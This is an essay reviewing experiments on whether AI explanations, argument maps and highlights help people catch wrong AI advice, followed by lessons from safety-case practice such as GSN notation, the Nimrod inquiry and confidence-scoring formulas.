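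The rationales made screeners follow the AI more often, especially when it recommended rejection, but their decisions were no better than those of screeners who saw only the recommendation. Screeners complied more when a rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, and Lane and colleagues take this to suggest that people used coherence as a shortcut. The finding is relevant to argument maps, which are designed to show how reasons fit together.

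*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a revised version of the research, in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The 2025 version reported that both kinds of recommendation led to better decisions than screening without AI. In both versions, adding a rationale to a recommendation brought no improvement.

The rationales don't seem to have made people generally more credulous. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the research, reports roughly 75 percent agreement with the AI with or without a rationale, compared with 54 percent among screeners who worked alone. Most of the extra agreement therefore came from the recommendation itself. The rationales mainly made screeners more likely to reject proposals, so they wrongly advanced fewer and wrongly rejected more.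 "Wrongly" here means against the judgment of a panel of four experts, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded.

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images. Wrong AI advice lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6 percent when it came alone and by 21.1 percent when it came with a written explanation. The explanations also often made them more confident in the wrong diagnosis. Physicians were harder to sway. Explanations did not significantly change their accuracy compared with advice alone, but their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. Physicians can look for the features an explanation mentions and know what they mean, while lay people often have to trust the explanation.

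Other research is also mixed. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that narrative explanations from language models increased reliance on AI, even when the AI was wrong, without improving accuracy. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of explanations and other interventions, of which seven reported better reliance on AI, five reported worse and six no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the results may apply more to the lay people in the skin study than to the physicians.

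### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The most promising account of these mixed results is based on effort. People who receive AI advice can work out the answer themselves, check the advice, or simply accept it, which takes the least effort. They have little reason to check an explanation if doing so takes about as much work as solving the problem. Overreliance should fall when an explanation makes checking much easier than solving, because people are then more likely to check.

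Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

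On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance, but on the largest (50 by 50 squares) it reduced it, as the account predicts. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

Some participants got the path through the maze as written directions, such as "left, up, right", instead of a highlighted line. The directions contained the same information, but people who read them overrelied more than people who saw the line, and about as much as people with no explanation. This is good evidence that a diagram can help people catch errors that they would miss in words. However, the line was drawn on the maze itself, so a mistake was visible as soon as the line met a wall. An argument map has no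 such background to check its arrows against. An arrow from a false premise looks the same as an arrow from a true one, so the reviewer has to look outside the map to tell which it is.

Fok and Weld make a similar argument from earlier research. They list 29 results on AI explanations and mark whether each explanation let people verify the answer. In the five cases where it did, people with the AI's help did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had produced the same kind of gain. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, which may have biased them toward calling an explanation verifiable if it had worked. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled how hard the checking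 was.

A written explanation can draw attention away from evidence even when the evidence is easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open two source documents in the same window with a click. They overwhelmingly named this evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But those who also got a prose explanation used the evidence less, turning to it when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. A reviewer who gets a fluent explanation of bad advice may therefore see no reason to open the documents.

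### What this predicts for argument maps

If overreliance depends on the effort of checking, a map should reduce it where the map leads the reviewer to a quick check that could expose a mistake. The four premises of the licensing map differ a good deal in how well they do this.

| Premise | A check the official could make | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities track training compute | Compare test results for existing models with the compute used to train them | Whether the pattern will hold for new models |
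| The ministry can measure compute | Try to measure a sample run | Little, if the sample is typical |
| A license will hold back a model's release until tests are complete | Read the draft law | Whether firms will obey it |
| Firms will not move their training abroad | Look up what firms did after similar laws | Most of the question |

The map should therefore help most with the second premise and least with the fourth. But the AI gives the second a probability of 0.95 and the fourth only 0.55, so the easiest premise to check is also the one least likely to be false.

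A map can help with forecasts to the extent that its boxes lead to evidence. Suppose the AI links the fourth box to a record of ten earlier licensing laws, and firms moved abroad after seven of them. The official can't check what firms will do this time, but she can check that record in an afternoon and lower the 0.55. If the box contains only the AI's opinion, the map doesn't make that opinion easier to check.

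Overreliance is also harder to define for forecasts. Licensing could be the best choice on the evidence and still fail because of an unlucky change of government abroad. Fok and Weld therefore propose judging reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, instead of by how a single decision turned out. To apply that standard, the official needs to know how often the AI's past forecasts came true, which the licensing map doesn't show.

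Even checking every box would not show that licensing beats the alternatives. Fok and Weld illustrate this with a maze that has three exits and ask which is nearest. A path drawn to the recommended exit shows that someone can get there, but not that the other two are farther away. They expect the explanation to help only if it shows the shortest path to each exit. By the same reasoning, the official would need comparable maps for the main alternatives, such as requiring firms only to report large training runs.

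A map could also make matters worse in a way the effort account doesn't predict. After confirming that the ministry can measure compute, the official may feel that she has checked the advice, and accept the forecast about firms too. The boxes look alike, so the map doesn't show her that she has tested only the easy one. Researchers could test for this with forecasts about past events whose outcomes the reviewers don't know. Some of the wrong advice would rest on a false premise that a reviewer could look up, and the rest on a forecast that failed. If maps reduced overreliance compared with prose in the first case but increased it in the second, people would be treating the checks they could make as a substitute for the ones they couldn't.

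## Experiments that show AI reasoning as a graph or as linked facts

At least three experiments have given people AI reasoning either as plain text or in a form that shows how its parts connect, and tested how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Graphs helped people reject wrong answers to verbal puzzles and find errors in school mathematics. But on visual puzzles an argument map made people's judgments worse, and colored highlights that linked facts to reasoning made people accept more wrong answers.

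### Argument maps for verbal and visual puzzles

Wang and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing argument maps as they would accompany AI advice. A language model, GPT-5.4, mapped the reasoning for each answer and then rewrote the map as prose, with headings and bullet points like a typical chatbot reply. Some participants read the prose and others saw the map. Both versions had the same content, but each box in the map showed only a few words until the reader pointed at it to see the whole sentence. Wang and colleagues shortened the text in the boxes after ten people who tried an early version complained that boxes full of text were no easier than reading the prose.

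The 204 participants, recruited online, each worked on 15 puzzles. About half got verbal puzzles, such as working out from a list of someone's activities when that person could have gone to the park. The rest got visual puzzles, which asked for the shape that completes a pattern in a grid. For each puzzle, participants gave their own answer, looked at the AI's reasoning, and gave a final answer. The AI's reasoning led to a wrong answer in five of the 15.

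The table shows how results with the map differed from results with prose. Error correction is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with correct ones.

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | −14 points | about +11 points |
| Underreliance | about +3 points | +19 points |
| Error correction | +13 points | −23 points |
| Satisfaction (scale of 1 to 7) | −0.76 | +0.74 |
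| Effort required (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.53 | +0.94 |

The two approximate figures are calculations from the paper's other results, and Wang and colleagues do not report either as a significant difference. They report a coefficient of −0.064 for how the map's effect on overreliance differed between the two kinds of puzzle. Their model codes each condition as −1 or +1, so the full difference is four times the coefficient, or 25.6 points. Since the map lowered overreliance by 14.4 points on verbal puzzles, it would have raised overreliance by about 11 points on visual ones. The same calculation for error correction gives −23.3 points, which matches the published figure. If the 11-point estimate is about as precise as the one for verbal puzzles, its margin of error is roughly 14 points, so overreliance on visual puzzles may not have risen at all.

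On verbal puzzles, the map helped people only with the hard ones, where overreliance fell by 20 points and error correction rose by 18. The rise in error correction matters because people who had only become more suspicious of the AI would reject more wrong answers but not necessarily find the right ones.

Some of the improvement may still have come from suspicion, since map readers also seem to have rejected slightly more right answers. Suppose, using invented figures, that prose readers accepted 95 percent of the right answers and 50 percent of the wrong ones. With the changes in the table, map readers would accept 92 and 36 percent. Then d', which measures how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones, would be 1.64 for prose readers and only 1.76 for map readers. Map readers would also lean less towards acceptance, with a c of −0.52 compared with −0.82 for prose readers.

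People solving verbal puzzles did better with the map than with the prose, but liked it less. They found it harder to use and felt they had learned less. One participant complained that once the AI "gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic". This may mean the map was working, because it made the error hard to ignore.

On visual puzzles, people were more satisfied with the map than with prose and found it more engaging and helpful, but they were worse at judging the answers. They spent 28 seconds on each puzzle with the map, compared with 37 with prose. Wang and colleagues liken this to the illusion of explanatory depth and conclude that the map gave flawed reasoning unwarranted credibility.

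That conclusion goes further than the data. If the map had simply made the AI more credible, people should have accepted more of its right answers as well. Over the 15 puzzles, map readers accepted about two fewer right answers and only about 0.5 more wrong ones. Perhaps many couldn't connect the words in the boxes with the shapes in the picture, gave up on the map, and kept their own first answer. This would also explain why they were faster. Illusory rigor requires a rise in acceptance or confidence, and the experiment did not measure how confident people were in each answer.

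Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of puzzle to how well a map fits the task. In a verbal puzzle, a box that says where someone was at 5 a.m. corresponds to a line of the text, so a reader can check it at a glance. To check a box about the shading of a shape, the reader has to go back to the picture. This agrees with the maze experiments, in which a line drawn on the maze made errors easy to see. But it doesn't fully explain why the map did worse than prose, which also described the pictures in words. Some prose readers also asked for marks on the picture. The map's very short labels may have left out details that readers needed.

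Policy advice consists of statements, so the verbal result is probably the better guide to how an official would use the licensing map. However, the errors in the experiment may have been easier to find than those in real advice. Two coders examined 60 of the maps the model wrote for wrong answers. Half drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, 43 percent contained invented or false evidence, and 17 percent omitted an important clue. Maps for right answers had almost none of these faults.

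So the quality of a map can indicate whether the answer is right, at least in puzzles where a wrong answer can't follow from the clues. The researchers had also tested and refined their instructions to the model, partly so that maps for wrong answers would contain flawed reasoning. Bad policy advice might instead rest on a sensible forecast that turns out to be false, and a reviewer could study its map closely without finding a flaw.

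The benefit also seems to have depended on participants' need for cognition, a taste for effortful thinking that the study measured with four questions before the puzzles. The map reduced high scorers' overreliance by about 20 points on verbal puzzles but made no reliable difference for the rest. Wang and colleagues conclude that a map helps only people who are willing to work through it.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Across both kinds of puzzle, the map reduced overreliance more, but also increased underreliance more, among people with a higher need for cognition. Need for cognition made no significant difference to the map's effect on error correction or on the overall share of good decisions. People who enjoy thinking may therefore have become more skeptical of the AI when they saw its map, without becoming much better at judging it. The analysis was exploratory,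 and splitting the participants this way left fairly small groups.

### A graph for finding errors in arithmetic

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 students at two American universities to check AI solutions to school mathematics problems, such as finding the area of a tiled bathroom, and identify the exact step where the reasoning went wrong. Each student saw ten solutions, all in the same format. One of the four formats was ordinary text, and the other three were interactive: text split into blocks, lines of simplified computer code, and a graph. The graph resembled an argument map, but its boxes held quantities and its links showed the calculations between them.

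| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Text in blocks | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution incorrect without reading it would have scored 90 percent, more than any group averaged. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced test with all nine types of error would have needed 18 questions, which they thought would tire the students.

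The overall scores do show that overreliance was lower with the graph. However students judged the one right solution, text readers must have accepted between 18 and 29 percent of the wrong ones, and graph readers between 5 and 16 percent. But because each student saw only one right solution, the experiment provides very little evidence about underreliance. Graph readers could have caught more errors partly because they became more suspicious of every solution.

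The results for finding the faulty step are more convincing, because readers can't identify it just by being suspicious. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a guess would have been right only about one time in five. Readers scored 19 points higher on this task with the graph than with ordinary text.

It's less clear that the boxes and links produced the gain. All three interactive formats did significantly better than ordinary text and did not differ significantly from one another. Unlike ordinary text, all three displayed the problem beside the solution, summarized the important numbers, gave each quantity its own color and had buttons for moving through the steps. Splitting the text into blocks and adding these features added 13 percentage points to the share of faulty steps that people found, which leaves at most 6 points for the graph itself.

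Zhou and colleagues also report that graph readers were the fastest, at 58 seconds per question compared with 65 for ordinary text, but no two formats differed significantly in speed. The paper gives the same test statistic, 13.12, for the overall differences in accuracy, in finding the faulty step and in time. Three sets of data are unlikely to produce identical results, so at least some of these figures are probably copying errors. The comparisons between pairs of formats don't have this problem.

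One of the nine error types was a missing step, the closest the experiment comes to a missing co-premise. The paper's appendix reports no significant difference in accuracy between formats for missing steps or any other single type of error. The interactive formats scored higher on most types, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that these formats help with different kinds of error. But each student saw only one error of each type, which gives about 30 answers per format, and a comparison that small can detect only differences of roughly 20 points or more. The graph could therefore make missing steps considerably easier to see, or no easier at all.

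The students could also have solved these problems themselves, so they had a simple way to check any step, which an official judging a forecast does not have.

### Highlights that link facts to reasoning

A link on an argument map lets a reader trace a conclusion back to its support, and color can do something similar in ordinary text. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) instructed language models to repeat each question with its key facts marked, then to mark the same facts wherever they used them in their reasoning. Each fact appeared on screen in the same color as its later uses.

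To test the effect on readers, the researchers collected 120 highlighted responses to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong, and made a plain version of each by removing the highlights. Because the wording was identical, this comparison isolates the effect of highlighting better than the other two. Each of 63 students saw ten responses, either all highlighted or all plain, and had up to two minutes to decide whether each was correct. The d' and c in the table are calculated from the groups' average acceptance rates.

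| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78.8% | 27.8% | 1.39 | −0.11 | 62 seconds |
| Highlighted | 84.5% | 45.2% | 1.14 | −0.45 | 47 seconds |

With highlights, students accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, but the increase was much larger for wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they caught fell from 72.2 to 54.8 percent. They were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and possibly worse. This result fits the definition of illusory rigor better than any result from the other two experiments. Nguyen and colleagues warn that highlighting may create a false sense of reliability.

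If the groups were of about equal size, the 17-point drop in wrong answers caught has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 6-point rise in right answers accepted has a margin of about 12 points and could easily be due to chance.

The scoring may have exaggerated the drop. When students ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded their verdict as "incorrect", which counted as a success if the AI was wrong. Students with plain text were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. But timeouts seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between the groups, because plain text would have had to cause extra timeouts on nearly 40 percent of the AI's wrong answers and only about 7 percent of its right ones.

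Whether highlights raise or lower total accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Let p be the share of its answers that are right. Compared with plain text, highlights have two effects, in percentage points:

- Gain on right answers: 5.66 × p
- Loss on wrong answers: 17.38 × (1 − p)

Total accuracy is the same with and without highlights when p = 17.38 / (17.38 + 5.66), or about 0.75. Highlights raise it only if the AI is right more than about 75 percent of the time. They lower it from about 76 to 70 percent when half of the AI's answers are right, as in the experiment, and raise it from 78 to 82 percent when 90 percent are right.

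Even that gain is weak support for highlights, because a student who accepted every answer unread would be right 90 percent of the time. Only when the AI is right between about 75 and 78 percent of the time do readers with highlights do better than both readers of plain text and people who accept every answer. Below that range plain text is better, and above it accepting every answer is better. Because the 6-point gain is uncertain, the true range could be wider or might not exist.

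Nguyen and colleagues are more optimistic. They estimate that highlights would raise people's accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 17 sets of test questions, since the models get most of the questions right. They assume that people would judge all 17 kinds of question as well as they judged the two in the experiment. Part of the estimated gain also comes from the models themselves, which gave more right answers when they had to mark the facts. For a set of questions about spatial relations, which the models answered correctly only 47 to 72 percent of the time, the same formula predicts that highlights would make people less accurate.

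Some of the wrong answers that students accepted suggest how highlights could mislead. One question asked how many field goals a football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The AI highlighted two but missed a third, which the passage mentioned a few lines later. Students who accepted the answer may have looked only at the highlighted facts. Another question asked for the shortfall on a festival that cost 420, when the organizer had 90 and a club would pay 84. The AI highlighted the right facts but did not subtract the club's share, so it answered 330 instead of 246, and no highlight drew attention to the missing step. These are only examples, but an argument map can be incomplete in the same two ways, by omitting a fact or a step in the reasoning.

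Zhou and colleagues also used matching colors in the interactive formats they tested, and students found more errors with those formats. The tasks may explain the difference. Students who checked the mathematics had to name the faulty step, had no time limit, and would soon have noticed that nearly every solution was wrong. Those who saw the highlighted responses were timed and only had to choose between "correct" and "incorrect". Colors may help people who are looking for an error but reassure people who just want to know whether an answer looks right. Researchers could test this by showing all participants the same highlighted answers and requiring only half the participants to name the fault.

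### Open-ended work

All three experiments used questions that had settled answers and contained nearly everything people needed to answer them. Unlike someone solving a logic puzzle, an official reading the licensing map has to ask whether relevant information is missing, as the staffing problem showed. Wang and colleagues point out that real reasoning often involves ambiguity and conflicting values that can't be divided into separate steps.

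In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to professional work. They asked 26 NASA researchers to edit two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, one comparing four papers and the other defending a paper against critics. The researchers could question an AI about the papers as they worked. For one draft, the AI's answers came with ordinary source citations. For the other, the software split the answers into claims, matched them to evidence in the papers, marked those without support, and listed points from the papers that the answers had left out.

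The researchers trusted the AI less when they saw its claims and evidence laid out (3.68 out of 7) than when they saw citations (4.22). But they did not edit the drafts significantly more. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged draft, their final texts scored 0.75 with the claims and 0.73 with citations. Their confidence in their edited text hardly changed either.

So showing the structure of an argument doesn't always raise trust. But the warnings may explain the drop, since few people would trust an AI more after seeing a list of its unsupported claims, and a map that an AI draws to justify its own advice would not normally include such a list. The software could also find omissions because it had four papers to compare the answers with, but nobody has a complete set of documents on what a ministry should consider before it licenses training runs.

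The measure of reliance is also crude. It counts changed words, so someone who polished the style of a whole paragraph would seem less reliant than someone who corrected one false number. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because they had rushed through without using the software. That was reasonable for testing the software, but people who rush may be the most likely to accept an AI's text without reading it.

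Pang and colleagues tested their reasoning tree on personal dilemmas, such as whether to step in when parents with failing memories mismanage their money. Sixteen people used both the tree and an ordinary text version, and could edit the AI's reasoning in either. With the tree, they felt more aware of the AI's assumptions and more confident about their decision, rating their confidence 6.06 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.06 for text. Their caution when reading the AI's response did not differ significantly between the two versions. Seven people felt more cautious with the tree, seven felt less cautious, and two noticed no difference.

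Illusory rigor could explain why people were more confident without any sign of better decisions, but a tool that really helped could produce the same ratings. People also answered questions about their circumstances while using the tree, which made the advice more personal and may have given them good reason to be confident. Since the dilemmas had no agreed answers, we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

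Other systems have had even less testing with users. *ReTrace* suggests that diagrams of a model's reasoning reduce excessive trust, but its user study was about comprehension. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes software that draws AI reasoning as a network and looks for errors in it. The developers measured how well it detected errors, but their only evidence from users is interviews with 16 people.

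A worked example in the small expert study by Vink and colleagues illustrates a risk that puzzles don't capture, although the study did not measure reliance. A researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, and the system links the claim that it does to 16 supporting items and four opposing ones. Twelve of the supporting items come from studies of mice. In the one clinical trial, 27.7 percent of patients responded when doctors added the drug to an existing treatment, compared with 36.0 percent on the existing treatment alone.

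The researcher in the example discovers this by coloring the boxes by source. A busy reviewer might just see 16 boxes against four. That impression can be wrong even if every box is true, so finding the faulty step, as people practiced in the puzzle experiments, would not be enough to correct it.

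## What safety engineering and intelligence analysis found with similar diagrams

Safety engineers have drawn arguments as diagrams since the 1990s, and regulators use such arguments to decide whether a signaling system or a reactor may go into service. Intelligence agencies teach analysts to lay out evidence in a matrix before they judge which explanation is most likely. Both methods became standard practice before anyone had tested them much. Experience in these fields is still the closest available to a long history of using argument maps in important decisions, but most of it concerns people who build the diagrams, while a reviewer given an AI's map only reads it.

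### Assurance cases and their notation

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as test reports, that a system is acceptably safe or secure. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace the approach to a British committee of the 1970s. The committee observed that rules prescribing particular precautions encouraged companies to comply without thinking, and were often out of date almost as soon as they took effect. A safety case instead requires a company to identify its own hazards and justify its own precautions. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write in *Safety Cases* that new systems in British defense, nuclear power and rail now need one before approval.

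The main way of drawing these arguments is the Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN. *Combining software evidence arguments and assurance* (2005) gives examples of its parts:

- A goal is a claim, such as "System can tolerate single component failures".
- A strategy describes how the argument for a goal proceeds, for instance by eliminating every hazard.
- A solution is an item of evidence, such as a fault tree for one hazard.
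- Context fixes what a term covers, such as which hazards the engineers have identified.
- A separate mark shows that a goal is undeveloped, meaning that the engineers still have to support it.

In GSN, all four premises on the licensing map would be marked as undeveloped goals, because the AI attached no evidence to them. An official might learn more from that mark than from the four probabilities.

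Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* lists designers, certifiers, operators who change procedures and engineers who modify the system years later among the readers of a safety case, and notes that experts disagree about whether diagrams or prose serve them best. The foreword to SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), which defines the notation, distinguishes an argument's authors from its readers and approvers. The distinction matters because a diagram could make the author think harder without helping the approver catch a bad argument, or it could do the reverse.

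### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a system safety engineer, objected in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Someone who is arguing that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this among the main criticisms of the method.

In Embedded's interview *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, Chris Hobbs, a safety engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, describes a puzzle he uses to demonstrate the bias. He shows people the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and lets them test other numbers to find the rule. They try 12, 14 and 16, hear that these fit, and wrongly conclude that the rule is even numbers. The rule is only that each number must be larger than the last. Testing 137 would have ruled out even numbers, but people tend to test numbers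 that fit the rule they already have in mind.

Defenders of safety cases have several replies. White (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts that authors set out to argue that a system is safe, but doubts that this amounts to confirmation bias. That seems fair, since an author can hope for one answer and still search for evidence against it, though the objection remains that many won't.

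In another message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, someone who had taught logical reasoning for decades said they had not really seen confirmation bias systematically affect how people assess arguments. This observation is about readers, whereas Leveson's objection is mainly about authors, so both could be right. But it is only one teacher's impression, and the experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that confirmation bias does affect readers, who objected to sound reasoning far more often when its verdict contradicted the dataset's label.

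Habli and colleagues reject criticisms that assume companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. Timing probably affects the size of that risk. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that companies that treat the safety case as paperwork are likely to write it after the fact, when it is subject to confirmation bias and can no longer influence the design. An AI that chooses its advice before mapping the reasons for it always makes the map after the fact.

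### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

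The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, names two fire risks that a careful safety case would have caught, one from the hot-air duct and one from a modification for refueling in flight. Haddon-Cave concluded that catching them would have prevented the accident.

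Graydon explains that most safety arguments have two main premises: that the engineers looked for hazards adequately, and that they have dealt with every hazard they found. The Nimrod safety case failed on both. It missed the key dangers, and it left 40 percent of the hazards it did list "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Even without knowing what was missing, a reader who checked the list could have seen that much of the work was unfinished.

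Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case then became a box-ticking exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the ministry accepted the contractor's work with little review or challenge, and that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked intelligent questions about it.

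An inquiry into one accident can't show that the format was to blame, because people who already believe an aircraft is safe might approve a bad case in prose just as readily. The lesson for reviewers is that prior belief and divided responsibility can weaken scrutiny. The people who wrote the case could expect an independent adviser to find their mistakes, while the ministry could take comfort from having hired specialists. An official who already favors licensing and knows that a capable AI has produced a detailed map is in a similar position.

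### Whether the notation changes the argument

If the form of a diagram encourages bias, we would expect people to build different arguments in different notations. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) tested whether notation influences an argument's structure. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, Hobbs (2019) cites the result as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) leads to confirmation bias. His explanation is that an analyst using GSN sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. However, an analyst writing prose for the same purpose would face the same temptation, so the purpose may matter more than the diagram.

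Later experience at Hobbs's company, BlackBerry QNX, points the same way. Between 2010 and 2016, the company prepared six safety cases for successive versions of its operating system, each as both a GSN diagram for the outside auditors and a network of probabilities to convince its own engineers. All six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 version, the company kept GSN but asked engineers to argue that the system was unsafe, then tried to eliminate each recorded doubt, which safety engineers call a defeater. This exposed more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. Thirteen of the remedies would take so long that the company had to ask the certifier for formal concessions.

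One problem concerned a program that checks code for faults. Programmers had to publish its results whenever they submitted a change for review. They had always said yes when asked whether they followed this rule. But when they were asked if they could think of a time they hadn't, some said they didn't always publish new results after revising a change. This had bothered them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report.

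This was not a controlled experiment. The engineers had already examined the product six times, some of the problems may have been new, and Hobbs was assessing his own company's method. But the notation stayed largely the same while the question changed, so the question is the likelier reason for the improvement. Auditors had approved professionally prepared diagrams six times, although Hobbs notes that they could have found the problems he describes without the new method. But to find the problem about code checks, they would have had to talk to the programmers, because nothing in the diagram pointed to it.

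### Calculating confidence from the diagram

Several researchers have proposed formulas to help regulators decide whether an argument is strong enough. Typically an expert rates each piece of evidence, and the formula combines the ratings into a level of confidence in the claim at the top. Graydon and Holloway, who work at NASA, reviewed twelve of these methods. They tested each method by altering its own published example and checking whether the result still made sense. Only nine methods had a suitable example, and all nine gave implausible results.

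The simplest method, by Yamamoto, rates every claim from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied) and gives each higher claim the weighted average of the claims below it. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with ten hazards. Nine have perfect ratings of 2. The tenth gets −1 because the only evidence is the opinion of the responsible engineer, who thinks the hazard probably isn't under control. The claim that the system is safe rests equally on the claim that the engineers have found all significant hazards, also rated 2, and the claim that they have dealt with them all.

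| Claim | Ten separate hazards | First nine merged into one |
|---|---|---|
| All identified hazards are dealt with | (9 × 2 − 1) / 10 = 1.70 | (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.50 |
| The system is safe | (2 + 1.70) / 2 = 1.85 | (2 + 0.50) / 2 = 1.25 |

In the first column, a system scores almost as high as possible even though its own engineer considers one of its hazards uncontrolled. The second column describes the same system with the same evidence. It differs only in listing nine hazards under one heading, and the score is 0.60 lower.

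The formula goes wrong because it averages co-premises, and a system with one uncontrolled hazard is unsafe even if nine others are under control. Adding near-certain premises also raises the average without making the argument stronger. If the AI added six co-premises to the licensing map, each 99 percent certain, the average probability would rise from 0.80 to 0.91, while the chance that all the premises hold, if they are independent, would fall slightly, from 0.38 to 0.35.

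Some of the other counterexamples involve evidence that only looks reassuring. One method judges a list of hazards by asking, among other things, whether someone independent checked it, whether workshop attendance was recorded, and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers with a long record of very poor work who check each other independently and attend every workshop. There is plenty of information showing that they are incompetent, but the method could still rate their list as highly trustworthy. In another method, confidence in the system's safety stayed fairly high even after Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the completeness of the hazard list to 0.1 percent.

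Graydon and Holloway found almost no evidence that the formulas work well on less extreme cases than these, though they accept that it is possible. The best evidence was an experiment with 31 master's students. The students' judgments differed from one method's output by about as much as they differed from the students' own earlier answers, but the researchers had used the same students' judgments to set the method's parameters. The only evidence for another method was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and the rest were neutral.

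Graydon and Holloway also warn that readers may trust a calculated figure more than a verbal judgment with equally weak support, which would be illusory rigor. Their review tested only formulas, so it shows that the numbers can be wrong but doesn't measure how many people would believe them.

A diagram can also make support look more independent than it is. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) was prompted by the discovery, after a safety case was finished, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on tests throughout the argument, but a conventional tree of claims cannot link evidence on different branches. In an example about train control, the researchers therefore labeled every item of evidence with details such as who wrote and approved it. Their program flagged a 29-page report that one reviewer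 had approved in under three hours. The same reviewer had approved almost all the test reports, and doubting her approvals cut the calculated confidence in the main claim by about two thirds. Someone reading the tree branch by branch might never have noticed that so many seemingly separate supports depended on one person.

### Whether safety cases work

After decades of use, nobody knows whether safety cases make systems safer than other uses of the same effort would. Habli and colleagues call the evidence poor. The main study relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience, and accounts of successful projects are little more than detailed anecdotes. A rival view is that engineers would do better to follow detailed standards written for their industry. Good evidence is hard to get because few safety cases are public and no company wants to pay to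 develop a system twice to compare methods. Habli and colleagues therefore leave open whether safety cases improve safety, and argue that researchers should first work out how a safety case could affect what engineers do, then test rival accounts.

They raise the possibility that safety cases work by making engineers understand their own systems better. If so, the benefit might disappear when software generates the argument, just as students' gains from building argument maps may not extend to people who receive finished ones.

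The question has become more pressing as researchers and some developers propose safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The usual argument that engineers have found and dealt with the hazards is harder to make for a system whose workings nobody fully understands. In his interview, Hobbs describes a German carmaker whose self-driving cars learned to get around a test track perfectly but couldn't drive an identical track elsewhere, because they had learned to turn at particular advertisements. A reviewer watching the cars on the first track could have confirmed a box that read "The car completes the test track without error."

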